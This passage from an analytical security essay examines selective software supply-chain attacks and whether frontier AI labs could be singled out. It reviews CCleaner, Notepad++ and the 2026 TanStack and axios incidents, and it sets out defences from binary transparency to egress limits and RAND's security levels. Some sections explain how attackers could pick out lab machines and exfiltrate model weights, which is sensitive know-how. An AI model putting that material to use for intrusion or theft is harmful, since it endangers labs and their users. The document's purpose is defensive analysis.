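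The published cases can't supply these proportions, because investigators sometimes treat selectivity as a reason to suspect a state. The developer of Notepad++, for example, wrote that a state-sponsored group would explain the narrow targeting. If many attributions rest partly on that reasoning, selective attacks will appear to come from states more often than they do.

Which victims the attackers chose is better evidence of their motive than how many they chose. The CCleaner operators did not select the machines in their database that apparently belonged to banks for the second stage, and thieves would hardly have skipped those. The victims of the DAEMON Tools attack were too varied to indicate a motive as clearly.

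## Whether an AI lab could be the intended target

A frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has much in common with the technology firms that the CCleaner attackers chose. Its most valuable files are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model. There appears to be no public case of attackers compromising widely used software and then selecting a frontier lab for the second stage. But in 2026, malware that attackers spread indiscriminately reached the AI companies OpenAI and Mistral, so labs are exposed to the first stage of such an attack.

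### The average machine's risk and the lab's

The CCleaner attackers chose about one in 41,000 of the machines that reported to them, but they did not choose at random. Of the 18 companies on their list when they lost the server, eight (44%) have a recorded delivery of the second stage. The average is so low because nearly all the other machines belonged to people the attackers had no interest in. A security manager whose company had installed the tampered version would therefore be mistaken to treat the average as the company's own risk and decide that an investigation wasn't worth the money.

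A lab can't know whether it is on a list, so it has to estimate. Tarnfield, an invented frontier lab, finds that one of its computers has been running a tampered program. Its security manager makes three assumptions:

- The computer has reported to the attackers' server.
- There is a 30% chance that Tarnfield is on the target list.
- The attackers send the second stage to every listed organisation that reports.

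Tarnfield's risk is then 30%. The average CCleaner machine's risk was 0.0024%, so Tarnfield's is about 12,000 times as high.

Nobody has measured the 30%, and it may be much too high or too low. But even if the chance were only 1%, Tarnfield's risk would still be about 400 times the average. The comparison is also between a whole company and a single computer. If Tarnfield had ten infected computers and the attackers entered just one, each computer's risk would be 3%, while Tarnfield's would still be 30%. The company's risk is the one that matters here, since the attackers may need only one computer.

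How much the lab should spend depends heavily on which figure it uses. Suppose an investigation costs $100,000 and would always find the second stage in time to prevent any loss. It would be worth the money only if the possible loss were more than about $4 billion at the CCleaner average, or $333,000 at 30%.

### What a clean result is worth

Real investigations miss things, especially malware that runs only in memory, as part of CCleaner's second stage did. Suppose Tarnfield's investigators have a 60% chance of finding a second stage if there is one, never raise a false alarm, and in this case find nothing.

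It helps to imagine 100 labs in the same position. The second stage is present at 30 of them, and investigators find it at 18 and miss it at 12. The other 70 labs get a clean result because there is nothing to find. That makes 82 clean results, of which 12 are wrong:

P(second stage | nothing found) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

The investigation has therefore only halved Tarnfield's risk. A better one would help much more:

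| Chance of finding a second stage that is there | Risk that remains after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A second investigation with the same 60% chance would lower the 15% to about 6%, but only if its failures were independent of the first one's. If the malware ran only in memory and the computer has since restarted, two teams examining its disk may both miss it. Tarnfield would probably learn more by having the second team search its network records.

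A clean result is also weak evidence that the lab won't be targeted the following week, because the attackers can still add it to their list while the first stage is running.

### How attackers would recognise a lab

Some facts would identify Tarnfield more easily than others, so its risk depends partly on how the attackers choose.

The simplest identifying clues are network domains and machine names, both of which the CCleaner server checked. A domain named after Tarnfield would identify the lab immediately, and a machine called TRAIN-OPS-12 would suggest that its user helps run the training systems. A lab that manages its laptops through a cloud service may have no such domain, and the attackers would then have to rely on machine names or other clues.

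Attackers who select at delivery would look for the lab's IP addresses. Public registers name the holders of many address ranges, though a small office often uses addresses registered to its internet provider. They would miss employees working from home unless the company routes all staff traffic through its own network. Automated jobs at a cloud provider use that provider's addresses, as do the jobs of thousands of other customers. This method would therefore find Tarnfield's offices more reliably than its remote staff or build systems.

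A list of installed programs could show that a computer's user trains AI models, but many students and hobbyists do too. If one in 1,000 of the CCleaner machines had software for training models, about 1,650 would match. If 20 of those belonged to Tarnfield, an attacker using only this filter would pick a Tarnfield machine about one time in 80. Filtering by the name of a program that only Tarnfield uses would be far more precise, but the attackers would have to know the name or notice it in the reports.

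Attackers might well notice an AI lab among their victims, because operators can browse the list of compromised machines. Avast listed some organisations that seemed to interest the CCleaner attackers but never received the second stage.

Attackers who select targets by MAC address would need to know the lab's addresses beforehand. The profiles from the DAEMON Tools attack could supply some if any of the profiled machines belonged to a lab employee.

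Malware that runs inside an automated build job may not need a profile, because the job's settings usually include the names of the project and the organisation that owns it.

### From a workstation to credentials, code and weights

The best public evidence of what malware can reach from an AI lab's workstation comes from an unselective attack. On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of free code for building web applications. Infobae's *OpenAI detecta robo de datos tras un fallo de seguridad* (2026) reports that an independent researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes. The malware, which stole credentials and tried to spread, still reached the computers of two OpenAI employees.

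According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into some of the internal source-code repositories that the two employees could access and took a limited number of credentials. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI had started rolling out a setting that blocks very new packages, but the two employees' computers didn't have it yet. The company found no sign that the attackers had taken other code, reached customer data, used the stolen credentials or come back.

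This is OpenAI's own account, though an outside forensics firm helped with the investigation. Its clean result is more convincing than Tarnfield's because these attackers sent the same malware to everyone, and there was less reason to expect a hidden second stage. Even so, automated malware that wasn't aimed at OpenAI got from two employees' computers into its source code repositories. Operators targeting the company could have searched by hand for a way further in.

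Mistral, a French AI company, was a victim of the same campaign. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group claiming responsibility, threatened to leak about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code and asked for $25,000. Mistral (2026) said one developer's device was involved and its infrastructure was unaffected. Both accounts can be true, since a developer's computer often holds copies of a company's code. However, TeamPCP had a reason to exaggerate.

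TeamPCP's offer suggests another way to single out a lab. Thieves can take credentials and code from every victim, then sort through it and keep or sell whatever belongs to an interesting company. This requires neither a target list in the malware nor a second stage on the victim's computer, so an investigator who looks only for a second stage would miss it.

Weights are harder to steal than code. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fill a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. Five gigabytes of code would take less than seven minutes. Some labs also protect their weights with extra controls, such as requiring a second person to approve access. An ordinary employee's laptop is therefore more likely to give attackers a first step toward the weights than a way to copy them directly. The laptop of someone who administers the training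 systems would be more useful, and a profile could help attackers find it.

Attackers may also settle for using a model without copying it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets programs use a service. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report, says the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors weren't supply-chain attackers in the sense used here, but malware on one of their computers might have been able to exploit the same flaw.

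### The lab as a distributor

Labs also publish software that many people install. OpenAI makes desktop apps for ChatGPT and for Codex, a coding agent that developers run on their own machines. Attackers who tampered with one of these programs could profile its users and select some for a second-stage attack, as the CCleaner attackers did with Piriform's customers. Many of those users are professional developers, so the attackers could search among them for the next software vendor to compromise.

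OpenAI has twice had to consider whether it was the intended target. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that signs its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of the axios library. The job had access to the signing certificate and the material for notarisation, Apple's check on apps distributed outside its store. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the malware probably failed to take the certificate because of the order and timing of the job's steps. The company replaced the certificate anyway, then had to replace its certificates again after the TanStack attack six weeks later.

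Attackers with a stolen certificate would still need to deliver a fake app to OpenAI's users, perhaps through a copied download page or a diverted update. OpenAI blocked further notarisation with the old certificates, so a Mac would reject a newly signed fake unless its user overrode the warning. That protects most people, but attackers targeting one engineer would only have to persuade that engineer to override it. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its certificates and no unauthorised changes to its published programs.

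The attackers did distribute malware to Mistral's customers. On 11 and 12 May, the TanStack worm published malicious versions of Mistral's software kits, which developers use to connect their programs to its models. They were available for about three hours on each of two public package sites. The JavaScript versions could not run because they referred to a missing file. The Python version ran and stole credentials whenever a program loaded it on Linux.

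The worm did not choose among Mistral's customers, but selective attackers could have used the same opportunity. If a lab is on a target list, the attackers may therefore want its customers more than its models. Avast suspected something similar about the telecommunications companies and hosting firms that interested the CCleaner attackers.

### The case that attackers would use another route

Most of the documented selective attacks involved Windows programs, several of them made for home users. A lab whose researchers work on Macs and Linux servers may have very few computers that could run a tampered copy of CCleaner or DAEMON Tools. Such a lab could be on a target list without being harmed, as Cisco apparently was in 2017.

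The objection is much weaker for developers' tools. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the backdoor in the axios library worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the malicious Mistral package ran only on Linux. Axios also has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 600,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek. At that rate, it would have more downloads in three hours than the number of machines that reported to the CCleaner server in a month. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* gives a total of more than 177 million downloads a week for all of TanStack's libraries. Far fewer machines would be infected than there are downloads, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many projects stay on older versions.

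Developers' packages have a drawback for selective attackers, though, because anyone can download and read them. Researchers caught both the axios and TanStack attacks within hours, so a target list in the package would soon become public. Keeping the list on a server would reveal less, but the attackers might have only a few hours to choose their targets. They would do best with a list prepared in advance, which could easily include a few well-known labs.

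An attacker can reach a lab through its contractors and suppliers even if the lab doesn't use the compromised software. A data-labelling company or an accountant may use Windows and install programs that the lab would not allow. Some suppliers also have access to the lab's systems or hold its employees' accounts.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron found flaws in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. The researchers, who were taking part in a bug bounty program, used them to gain access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to internal email.

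But the Hacktron case also supports a stronger objection, that a state has little reason to spend months tampering with a popular program if it can break in quickly, send convincing emails to employees or recruit an insider. The researchers, with help from Anthropic's models, needed less than three days to get in. If a state wants a model's abilities rather than the weights, it may not have to break in at all, because companies can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

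These alternatives make it unlikely that anyone would compromise a mass-market program only to reach one lab. They matter less to a group that already controls such a program for other reasons. Adding a lab's domain to the target list takes a minute, and the operators can then wait to see whether one of the lab's machines checks in.

The operators would have to weigh that against the risk of exposure. A lab with a good security team might notice the second stage, as FireEye did in the SolarWinds attack, and the operators could then lose access to all their other victims. A group that already had a quieter way into the lab might not select it for the second stage, so 30% is probably too high for such a group.

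### What labs and governments have said about theft

AI labs have publicly treated theft of their model weights as a serious risk since at least 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically".

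According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that it had designed those safeguards to resist criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It said no frontier developer could yet withstand either of the last two groups. It also expected weights to become a more attractive target as labs made it harder to extract their models' abilities in other ways.

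In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta relays a later Financial Times report that both companies were at or below the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that this was "well below" what a lab needs to defend against a highly capable state attacker such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require labs to do more.

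The ratings are less certain than the headlines suggest. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes them to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic's admission is better evidence, at least about Anthropic, because a company seldom gains by publicising its own weaknesses.

The US government has also accused Chinese companies of taking American labs' technology. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

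If the accusation is correct, it shows strong demand for what the labs have. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese state hackers would use a supply-chain compromise to get it, because distillation requires accounts and money but no break-in. The groups that investigators suspect of the CCleaner and Notepad++ attacks are also separate from the companies in the advisory, and nobody has shown that the groups work for those companies.

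After the TanStack attack, OpenAI warned that attackers increasingly target shared software "rather than any single company". That describes the two attacks that reached OpenAI in 2026. In a selective attack, however, attackers can use shared software to reach a single company, and a lab that saw only the first stage would struggle to tell which kind of attack it was.

### How much the lack of a public case proves

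Neither OpenAI's nor Mistral's account of the 2026 attacks describes a second stage that only chosen victims received. The older selective attacks also reveal little about labs, because AI labs had far less that a state would want to steal in 2017 and 2018, when attackers tampered with NetSarang's tools, CCleaner and ASUS Live Update. Of the later cases, Notepad++ and DAEMON Tools are the most relevant, but most of what is known about their victims comes from Kaspersky, which would be unlikely to see an infection at an American lab because the US bans its software.

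A lab that discovered such an attack might also keep it quiet. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* relays a 2024 New York Times report that, more than a year earlier, an intruder had entered an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed technical details of their work. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the forum held no customer data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at the company, argued that its security left it open to more serious intrusions by states.

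Suppose there was a 30% chance that attackers had chosen some lab in this way, a 50% chance that anyone would discover it, and a 50% chance that the lab would then make it public. Only a quarter of such attacks would become known. Hearing nothing would therefore lower the 30% to about 24%:

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) ≈ 24%

Labs now have more reason to disclose attacks, and OpenAI published both of its 2026 incidents within two weeks. But OpenAI could hardly have kept those incidents secret, because it had to tell users to update their Mac apps. A lab would not have to tell its customers about a second stage on one researcher's laptop.

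## Defences when only the target receives the payload

Companies usually learn about malware from one another. A company that attackers have singled out can't count on this, because it may have the only copy. It needs defences that work before anyone has recognised the malware. Some of these compare the company's software with other organisations', and others restrict what any program can run, contact or send out.

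### Why the usual checks fail

Many companies try an update on a test machine before installing it everywhere. If the attackers choose their victims at delivery, the test machine may get the genuine file. If they choose later, it gets a first stage that never fetches a second. The test works better if the machine resembles a real one. At a company on the CCleaner target list, a test machine on the company's network domain would have met the server's criteria, and the testers might have seen the second stage arrive. Testing on the same machine would not have revealed the ASUS attack unless its MAC address was on the attackers' list.

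Searching for other victims' indicators can also falsely reassure defenders. Kaspersky (2026) warned in a press release that Notepad++ users who had searched for the published indicators and found nothing "should not assume they're in the clear". It could not rule out further, undiscovered infection chains. Kaspersky's advice that customers apply its search rules to records from September 2025 onwards also left a gap, because the company had seen the first malicious update in late July.

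A vendor's assurance that nearly all users are safe can be true but almost useless to a likely target. Avast's first all-clear for CCleaner was wrong, but even a correct statement that 99.99% of users had escaped the second stage would not have reassured Samsung, one of the targets.

### Which defence suits which attack

| Defence | Victims chosen at delivery | Target list in the first stage | Victims chosen on the command server | Key withheld |
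|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary transparency, comparing downloads | Strong | Weak if the vendor released the file | Weak if the vendor released the file | Weak if the vendor released the file |
| Reproducible builds | Strong if the target checks its own copy | Strong if the source code is clean | Strong if the source code is clean | Strong if the source code is clean |
| Delayed, mirrored updates | Weak without a comparison | Depends on how soon someone finds the attack | Depends on how soon someone finds the attack | Depends on how soon someone finds the attack |
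| Software allowlist | Strong against an unapproved installer | May stop the second stage | May stop the second stage | Weak, because the payload is in an approved file |
| Hiding identifying details | Some help | No help | Some help | Some help |
| Blocking unapproved connections | Strong if the file comes from the attackers' server | Strong | Strong if it covers DNS | Strong if it covers DNS |

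These ratings follow from how the attacks worked, not from trials. Environmental keying would change the last row, because a payload that derives its key from the machine can run without first making a network connection. Blocking connections would then only stop it from sending anything out.

### Binary transparency and comparing downloads

Binary transparency closes the gap that code signing leaves, which is that a customer can't tell whether everyone else received the same file. It works in four steps:

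1. The vendor computes a hash of each release and submits it to a public log.
2. The log adds the hash to the end of its list and publishes a short summary computed from all the entries. Anyone who later changed an old entry would also change the summary.
3. The customer's updater downloads the release with a proof that its hash is in the log, and refuses to install it if the proof fails.
4. The vendor and outside monitors read the log and look for releases that the vendor didn't make.

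If the group attacking Brandvold Optics sends the company a special version of the screenshot tool, the updater rejects that version unless it is in the log. If the group logs it, the vendor can see a release it doesn't recognise. This defence works even if the group has stolen the vendor's signing key, a case that the repaired Notepad++ updater doesn't cover.

The log's operator could cheat by showing Brandvold one list and everyone else another. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* proposes that separate logs record each other's summaries, so that a false list would conflict with those published by other operators. *Contour* (2017) objects to relying on log comparisons after installation, because an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the comparison and a malicious update, once running, can switch it off. Contour therefore checks each release before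 installation against a record in the Bitcoin blockchain, which would be extremely hard for a single attacker to rewrite.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* tested its log design on two years of real updates for APT, a program that installs software on many Linux systems. The test exposed many anomalies, such as packages with missing source code. This is good evidence that a log makes irregularities visible, but the test did not involve catching an attacker.

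A customer needs the vendor's help to set up such a log, but it can compare downloads on its own. Brandvold could fetch each update through its office, a home connection and a rented server abroad, then check that the hashes match. This needs little more than a script and some storage. ManageEngine caught the AOMEI attackers with a related method, monitoring the vendor's servers until a file changed.

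A company that compares copies of an update to detect tampering must include the copy its own updater received, because a fresh download may be clean. Matching copies fetched through the same office IP address prove little, because the attackers could have sent the malicious file each time. Harmless differences cause false alarms, for example when a vendor releases an update to a few customers first or builds a separate installer for each licence.

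Both methods are weak if the vendor releases one tampered file to everyone. CCleaner 5.33 would have appeared in a log as an ordinary release, and every download would have matched. In the ASUS attack, however, the attackers altered an old installer and apparently bypassed the company's usual signing device, so ASUS might have noticed unfamiliar releases in a log if someone there had been reading it.

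### Reproducible builds

Two builds of the same program often differ slightly, sometimes because each file contains the time it was made. In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences, so anyone with the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild a release and compare their results with the vendor's.

Rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the result with the distributed file can expose a hidden targeting condition, provided that the attackers did not alter the source code. Defenders don't have to trigger or find the condition, because any added code makes the two files differ. The ASUS attackers overwrote part of a finished installer, which a rebuild from clean source code would have revealed. A rebuild would probably have revealed the CCleaner attack too, if the attackers made their change on the build server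 they controlled. The M.E.Doc attackers had access to the source code, and a rebuild from tampered source code would reproduce the backdoor.

Vendors do most of the work of making builds reproducible, since they have to remove every source of variation from the build and keep old tools available. Outsiders also need the source code to check a release, and makers of commercial software seldom publish it. These vendors could still rebuild each release on a separate system and compare the results, so attackers would have to compromise both systems. A lab can do the same for its own software.

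### Delayed and mirrored updates

A company can delay installing a new release so that others try it first. OpenAI was introducing a setting for this when the TanStack attack reached it. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious TanStack and axios packages, because researchers caught both attacks within hours.

Waiting longer to install updates would have avoided some of the selective attacks. NetSarang warned its customers 20 days after the tampered release, and the DAEMON Tools attack became public after 27 days, so a company that waited 30 days would have avoided both. The same company could still have installed the tampered CCleaner, because its wait would have ended four days before Piriform's announcement. The ASUS and SolarWinds attacks lasted so long that no practical delay would have helped.

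Waiting before installing an update doesn't by itself protect a company if the attackers choose their victims at delivery, because nobody else is examining the malicious file during the wait. The company also has to download its copy on the first day and compare it with other people's copies when the wait ends.

A mirror can help a company defend against selective targeting. This internal server downloads each update once and supplies the same copy to all the company's machines. Attackers who see only the mirror's request can't pick out one engineer, and the mirror keeps a copy that investigators can examine later. However, if the attackers send the mirror a malicious file, it will distribute that file to everyone in the company.

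The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, so the danger can rise during the delay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends more frequent software updates as a lab's security improves, from "moderately frequent" at the lowest of its five levels to "very frequent" at the third. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) describes October 2024 plans to deploy patches quickly and restrict access for devices that fall behind.

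A company can delay ordinary releases and install urgent fixes at once, but attackers can exploit this compromise by making a malicious update look urgent. In 2018, ASUS customers reported "critical" updates that had no name. Before waiving the delay, a company should confirm from a source other than the updater that the flaw exists and that the release fixes it.

### Software allowlists

With an allowlist, the operating system runs only approved programs. This doesn't depend on recognising malware, so it can stop a file that only one company received. Anthropic's 2024 plans included an allowlist for every employee's computer and scanning of incoming packages. The company called the plans non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place, but didn't say which.

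An allowlist that approves everything signed by a trusted publisher would have admitted the tampered versions of CCleaner and ASUS Live Update. If the list instead approves each file by its hash, someone must review every new version, but a reviewer would have had little reason to reject the tampered versions either. Allowlists work better against the malware that follows. Cisco Talos found that none of the files dropped by CCleaner's second-stage installer were signed. These files were libraries, so an allowlist could have blocked them only if it covered libraries as well as stand-alone programs.

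The Notepad++ attackers partly avoided this problem by bringing genuine programs, including an old slideshow maker with a known flaw. A company that trusted all well-known publishers might have let it run, while one that approved only the programs its staff needed would probably have blocked it. Neither approach would have stopped the NetSarang payload, which was already inside an approved library and ran in memory.

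Strict lists of approved programs are hard to apply to researchers, who constantly write and run new code. Once a company approves an interpreter for a language such as Python, both staff and intruders can run any script through it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, applies its strictest rules to the systems that hold the model weights. Only tested and signed code may run on those systems, and staff do other research elsewhere.

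### Hiding a machine's identity and blocking its reports

A lab can make its machines harder to recognise. If Tarnfield, the invented lab, renamed TRAIN-OPS-12 to LT-4821 and used a meaningless domain name, neither name would match a list of AI companies. Tarnfield could also send its update requests through an outside service that many organisations share. Attackers targeting Tarnfield would then have to send the malicious file to all of that service's users, which would make the attack easier to discover.

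Renaming machines makes more work for administrators, who then need a private record of what each one does, and changing an established domain can break other systems. Even then, a profile may still include the user's name or a program that only Tarnfield has. Removing identifying details from outgoing traffic also doesn't affect malware that compares MAC addresses on the computer itself.

Blocking unapproved connections is usually more effective, because most first stages need a reply from an outside server. The company lists the servers that each group of machines may contact, and its firewall blocks the rest. The SolarWinds compromise gives some evidence that this works. Some customers installed the tampered update on networks where the backdoor couldn't reach its server, so the attackers couldn't use it to select those machines for a second stage.

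A blocked connection also gives defenders a useful warning. ASUS's tampered updater contacted the command server only from machines on the target list, so a single refused connection could have exposed the malware and shown the machine's owner that they were a target.

The list of approved servers must cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. NetSarang's backdoor hid its reports in DNS lookups, some of which went through the machine's usual DNS server, so a firewall that checked only web traffic would have missed them. Attackers can also use servers that the company has good reason to approve. The M.E.Doc backdoor received commands from the vendor's own update server, and CCleaner's second stage could find its next command server through GitHub, which most software developers need.

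Developers contact so many sites that a single list of allowed sites for all their programs will either be very long or keep blocking sites they need. Separate rules for each program can be stricter, since a text editor, for example, needs to contact few sites besides its vendor's. Kaspersky's search rules for the Notepad++ attack look for suspicious connections from the editor's own processes, though customers may have to adjust some of the rules to avoid false alarms.

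### Limiting how much data can leave

A lab can also limit the amount of data that leaves the systems holding its weights, whatever the destination. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they got in.

For a trillion-parameter model of 1 terabyte (1 million megabytes), the speed limit determines how long a thief needs to copy the weights:

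- At 100 megabytes a second, copying takes 10,000 seconds, or just under 3 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.

The slower limit gives the lab more time to notice the theft, though it doesn't prevent it. If the lab has a 10% chance of discovering the theft each day, the thief has about a 99% chance of finishing undetected at the faster speed and 28% (0.9¹²) at the slower one. To make the copying take a year, the lab would have to limit transfers to about 32 kilobytes a second.

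Such a low limit is difficult for a lab with many customers. If 10 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the lab sends out 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 3.5 megabytes a second. A limit just large enough for that traffic would let a thief take 1 terabyte in a little over three days, but only by displacing every customer's answers.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing a model's answers before sending them out. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so the lab could set a tighter limit on outbound data without cutting off its customers. The paper also outlines a layered system in which the most capable model sends out only short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full text for the customer. Thieves can use compression too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera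 and colleagues (2026) found in tests on small models that weights can be compressed much further than usual, so labs should set their limits with a wide margin.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if other defences fail or nobody detects the theft. They don't specify a number because it depends on the model's size and on how long a theft the lab is prepared to guard against. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

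A limit on the rate of outgoing data does little to protect anything small. At 1 megabyte a second, the 5 gigabytes of source code that TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral would take 83 minutes to transfer, and a password or API key would take far less than a second. RAND notes that an engineer could memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. The limit also protects only the systems behind it. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

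Decoys can help detect the theft of small items such as passwords. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would raise an alarm when an intruder touched them, and a lab could plant false passwords in the same way. Decoys suit selective attacks because the operators often explore a network by hand. But an intruder who takes only the credentials on the first laptop and leaves may never touch a decoy.

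### What to do after finding a first stage

A likely target should treat any first stage on one of its machines as a full compromise, even if it finds no second stage, because investigators can miss one and the attackers can still send one. The response has five steps:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running, because a restart erases malware that exists only in memory.
2. Copy the memory and then the disk. Save the installer and the network, DNS and login records before the systems that hold them overwrite them.
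3. From a clean machine, replace every password, key and certificate that the infected machine could reach.
4. Search the rest of the network for anyone using the old credentials since the first tampered release. Piriform's intruders reached a second computer within a day.
5. Rebuild the machine from a clean copy of its operating system, and restore files only from backups made before that release.

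Cisco Talos gave similar advice after the CCleaner attack. It argued that people often play down incidents they don't fully understand, and that security companies should be cautious in their advice until they know the details.

Disconnecting one machine may alert attackers who have already reached others. If the lab finds signs of a wider intrusion, it may do better to watch briefly and then disconnect all the affected machines at once. But the attackers can keep copying files while the lab watches, so this makes sense only if the lab can monitor them closely.

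The cost of rebuilding depends mostly on how many machines ran the first stage. Suppose each one costs $5,000 to copy, rebuild and supply with new credentials, and that a 15% risk of a second stage remains after a clean search, as in the earlier Tarnfield example. Rebuilding 20 machines costs $100,000 and is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than about $670,000. Rebuilding 5,000 costs $25 million and is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than about $167 million. For comparison, RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra.

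These figures count only losses that rebuilding can still prevent, because it can't recover what the attackers have already copied. The rule also doesn't suit everyone. At the average CCleaner machine's risk, spending $5,000 on one computer would make sense only if it prevented a loss of more than $200 million.

A likely target will also apply the rule to indiscriminate attacks, since it can't tell the difference at first. Two such attacks reached OpenAI within six weeks in 2026. A lab can prepare by keeping little data on laptops and automating their setup, so that replacing one takes an hour instead of a day.

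### RAND's security levels and the labs' standards

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
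| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, including several kinds of supply-chain attack. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what the two strongest groups could do. RAND offers its security levels as guidance, not as a complete standard.

The groups suspected of the CCleaner and Notepad++ attacks best fit RAND's description of SL4 attackers. RAND assumes that such attackers can run more than 100 operations a year, so they could target a lab even if it isn't their top priority. SL3 already calls for a lab to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, but RAND did not design that level to withstand state-backed groups. Hardware limits on outgoing data first appear at SL4.

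In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to achieve it. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

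The draft would cut the lab's most sensitive network off from all others. A first stage there could not report to a command server or receive a key, so most of the selection methods in the earlier cases would fail. Its requirement to test code beforehand would help less, because a test machine may not meet the attackers' targeting condition. A payload with environmental keying could still run on the isolated network and sabotage the lab's work, even if it couldn't send anything out. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

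Anthropic's published standard is less demanding. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic judged its ASL-3 security safeguards by whether they gave model weights a high level of protection from non-state attackers. In May 2025, the month it activated those safeguards, it changed the policy so that they no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard therefore resembles SL3 but covers fewer insiders.

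In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, saying the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. That argument is reasonable for measures that slow research, such as cutting off a network, but weaker for comparing downloads or rebuilding a few laptops, which cost little and protect the lab's own property whatever its competitors do.

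Anthropic's public goals include research into "unprecedented levels of information security", and it reported in April 2026 that the planned projects had begun. These goals are nonbinding, and Anthropic grades itself on them. None of the three policy updates it published between April and the end of May announced a new security standard against state attackers.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists the security of model weights among their common components. This doesn't show how strong an attacker each company can resist. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, which is consistent with both the Financial Times report and Anthropic's admission about state attackers.

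Most of these standards focus on weights, although an infected laptop is more likely to hold code and research notes. A later RAND report defines five similar levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It describes them as far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.
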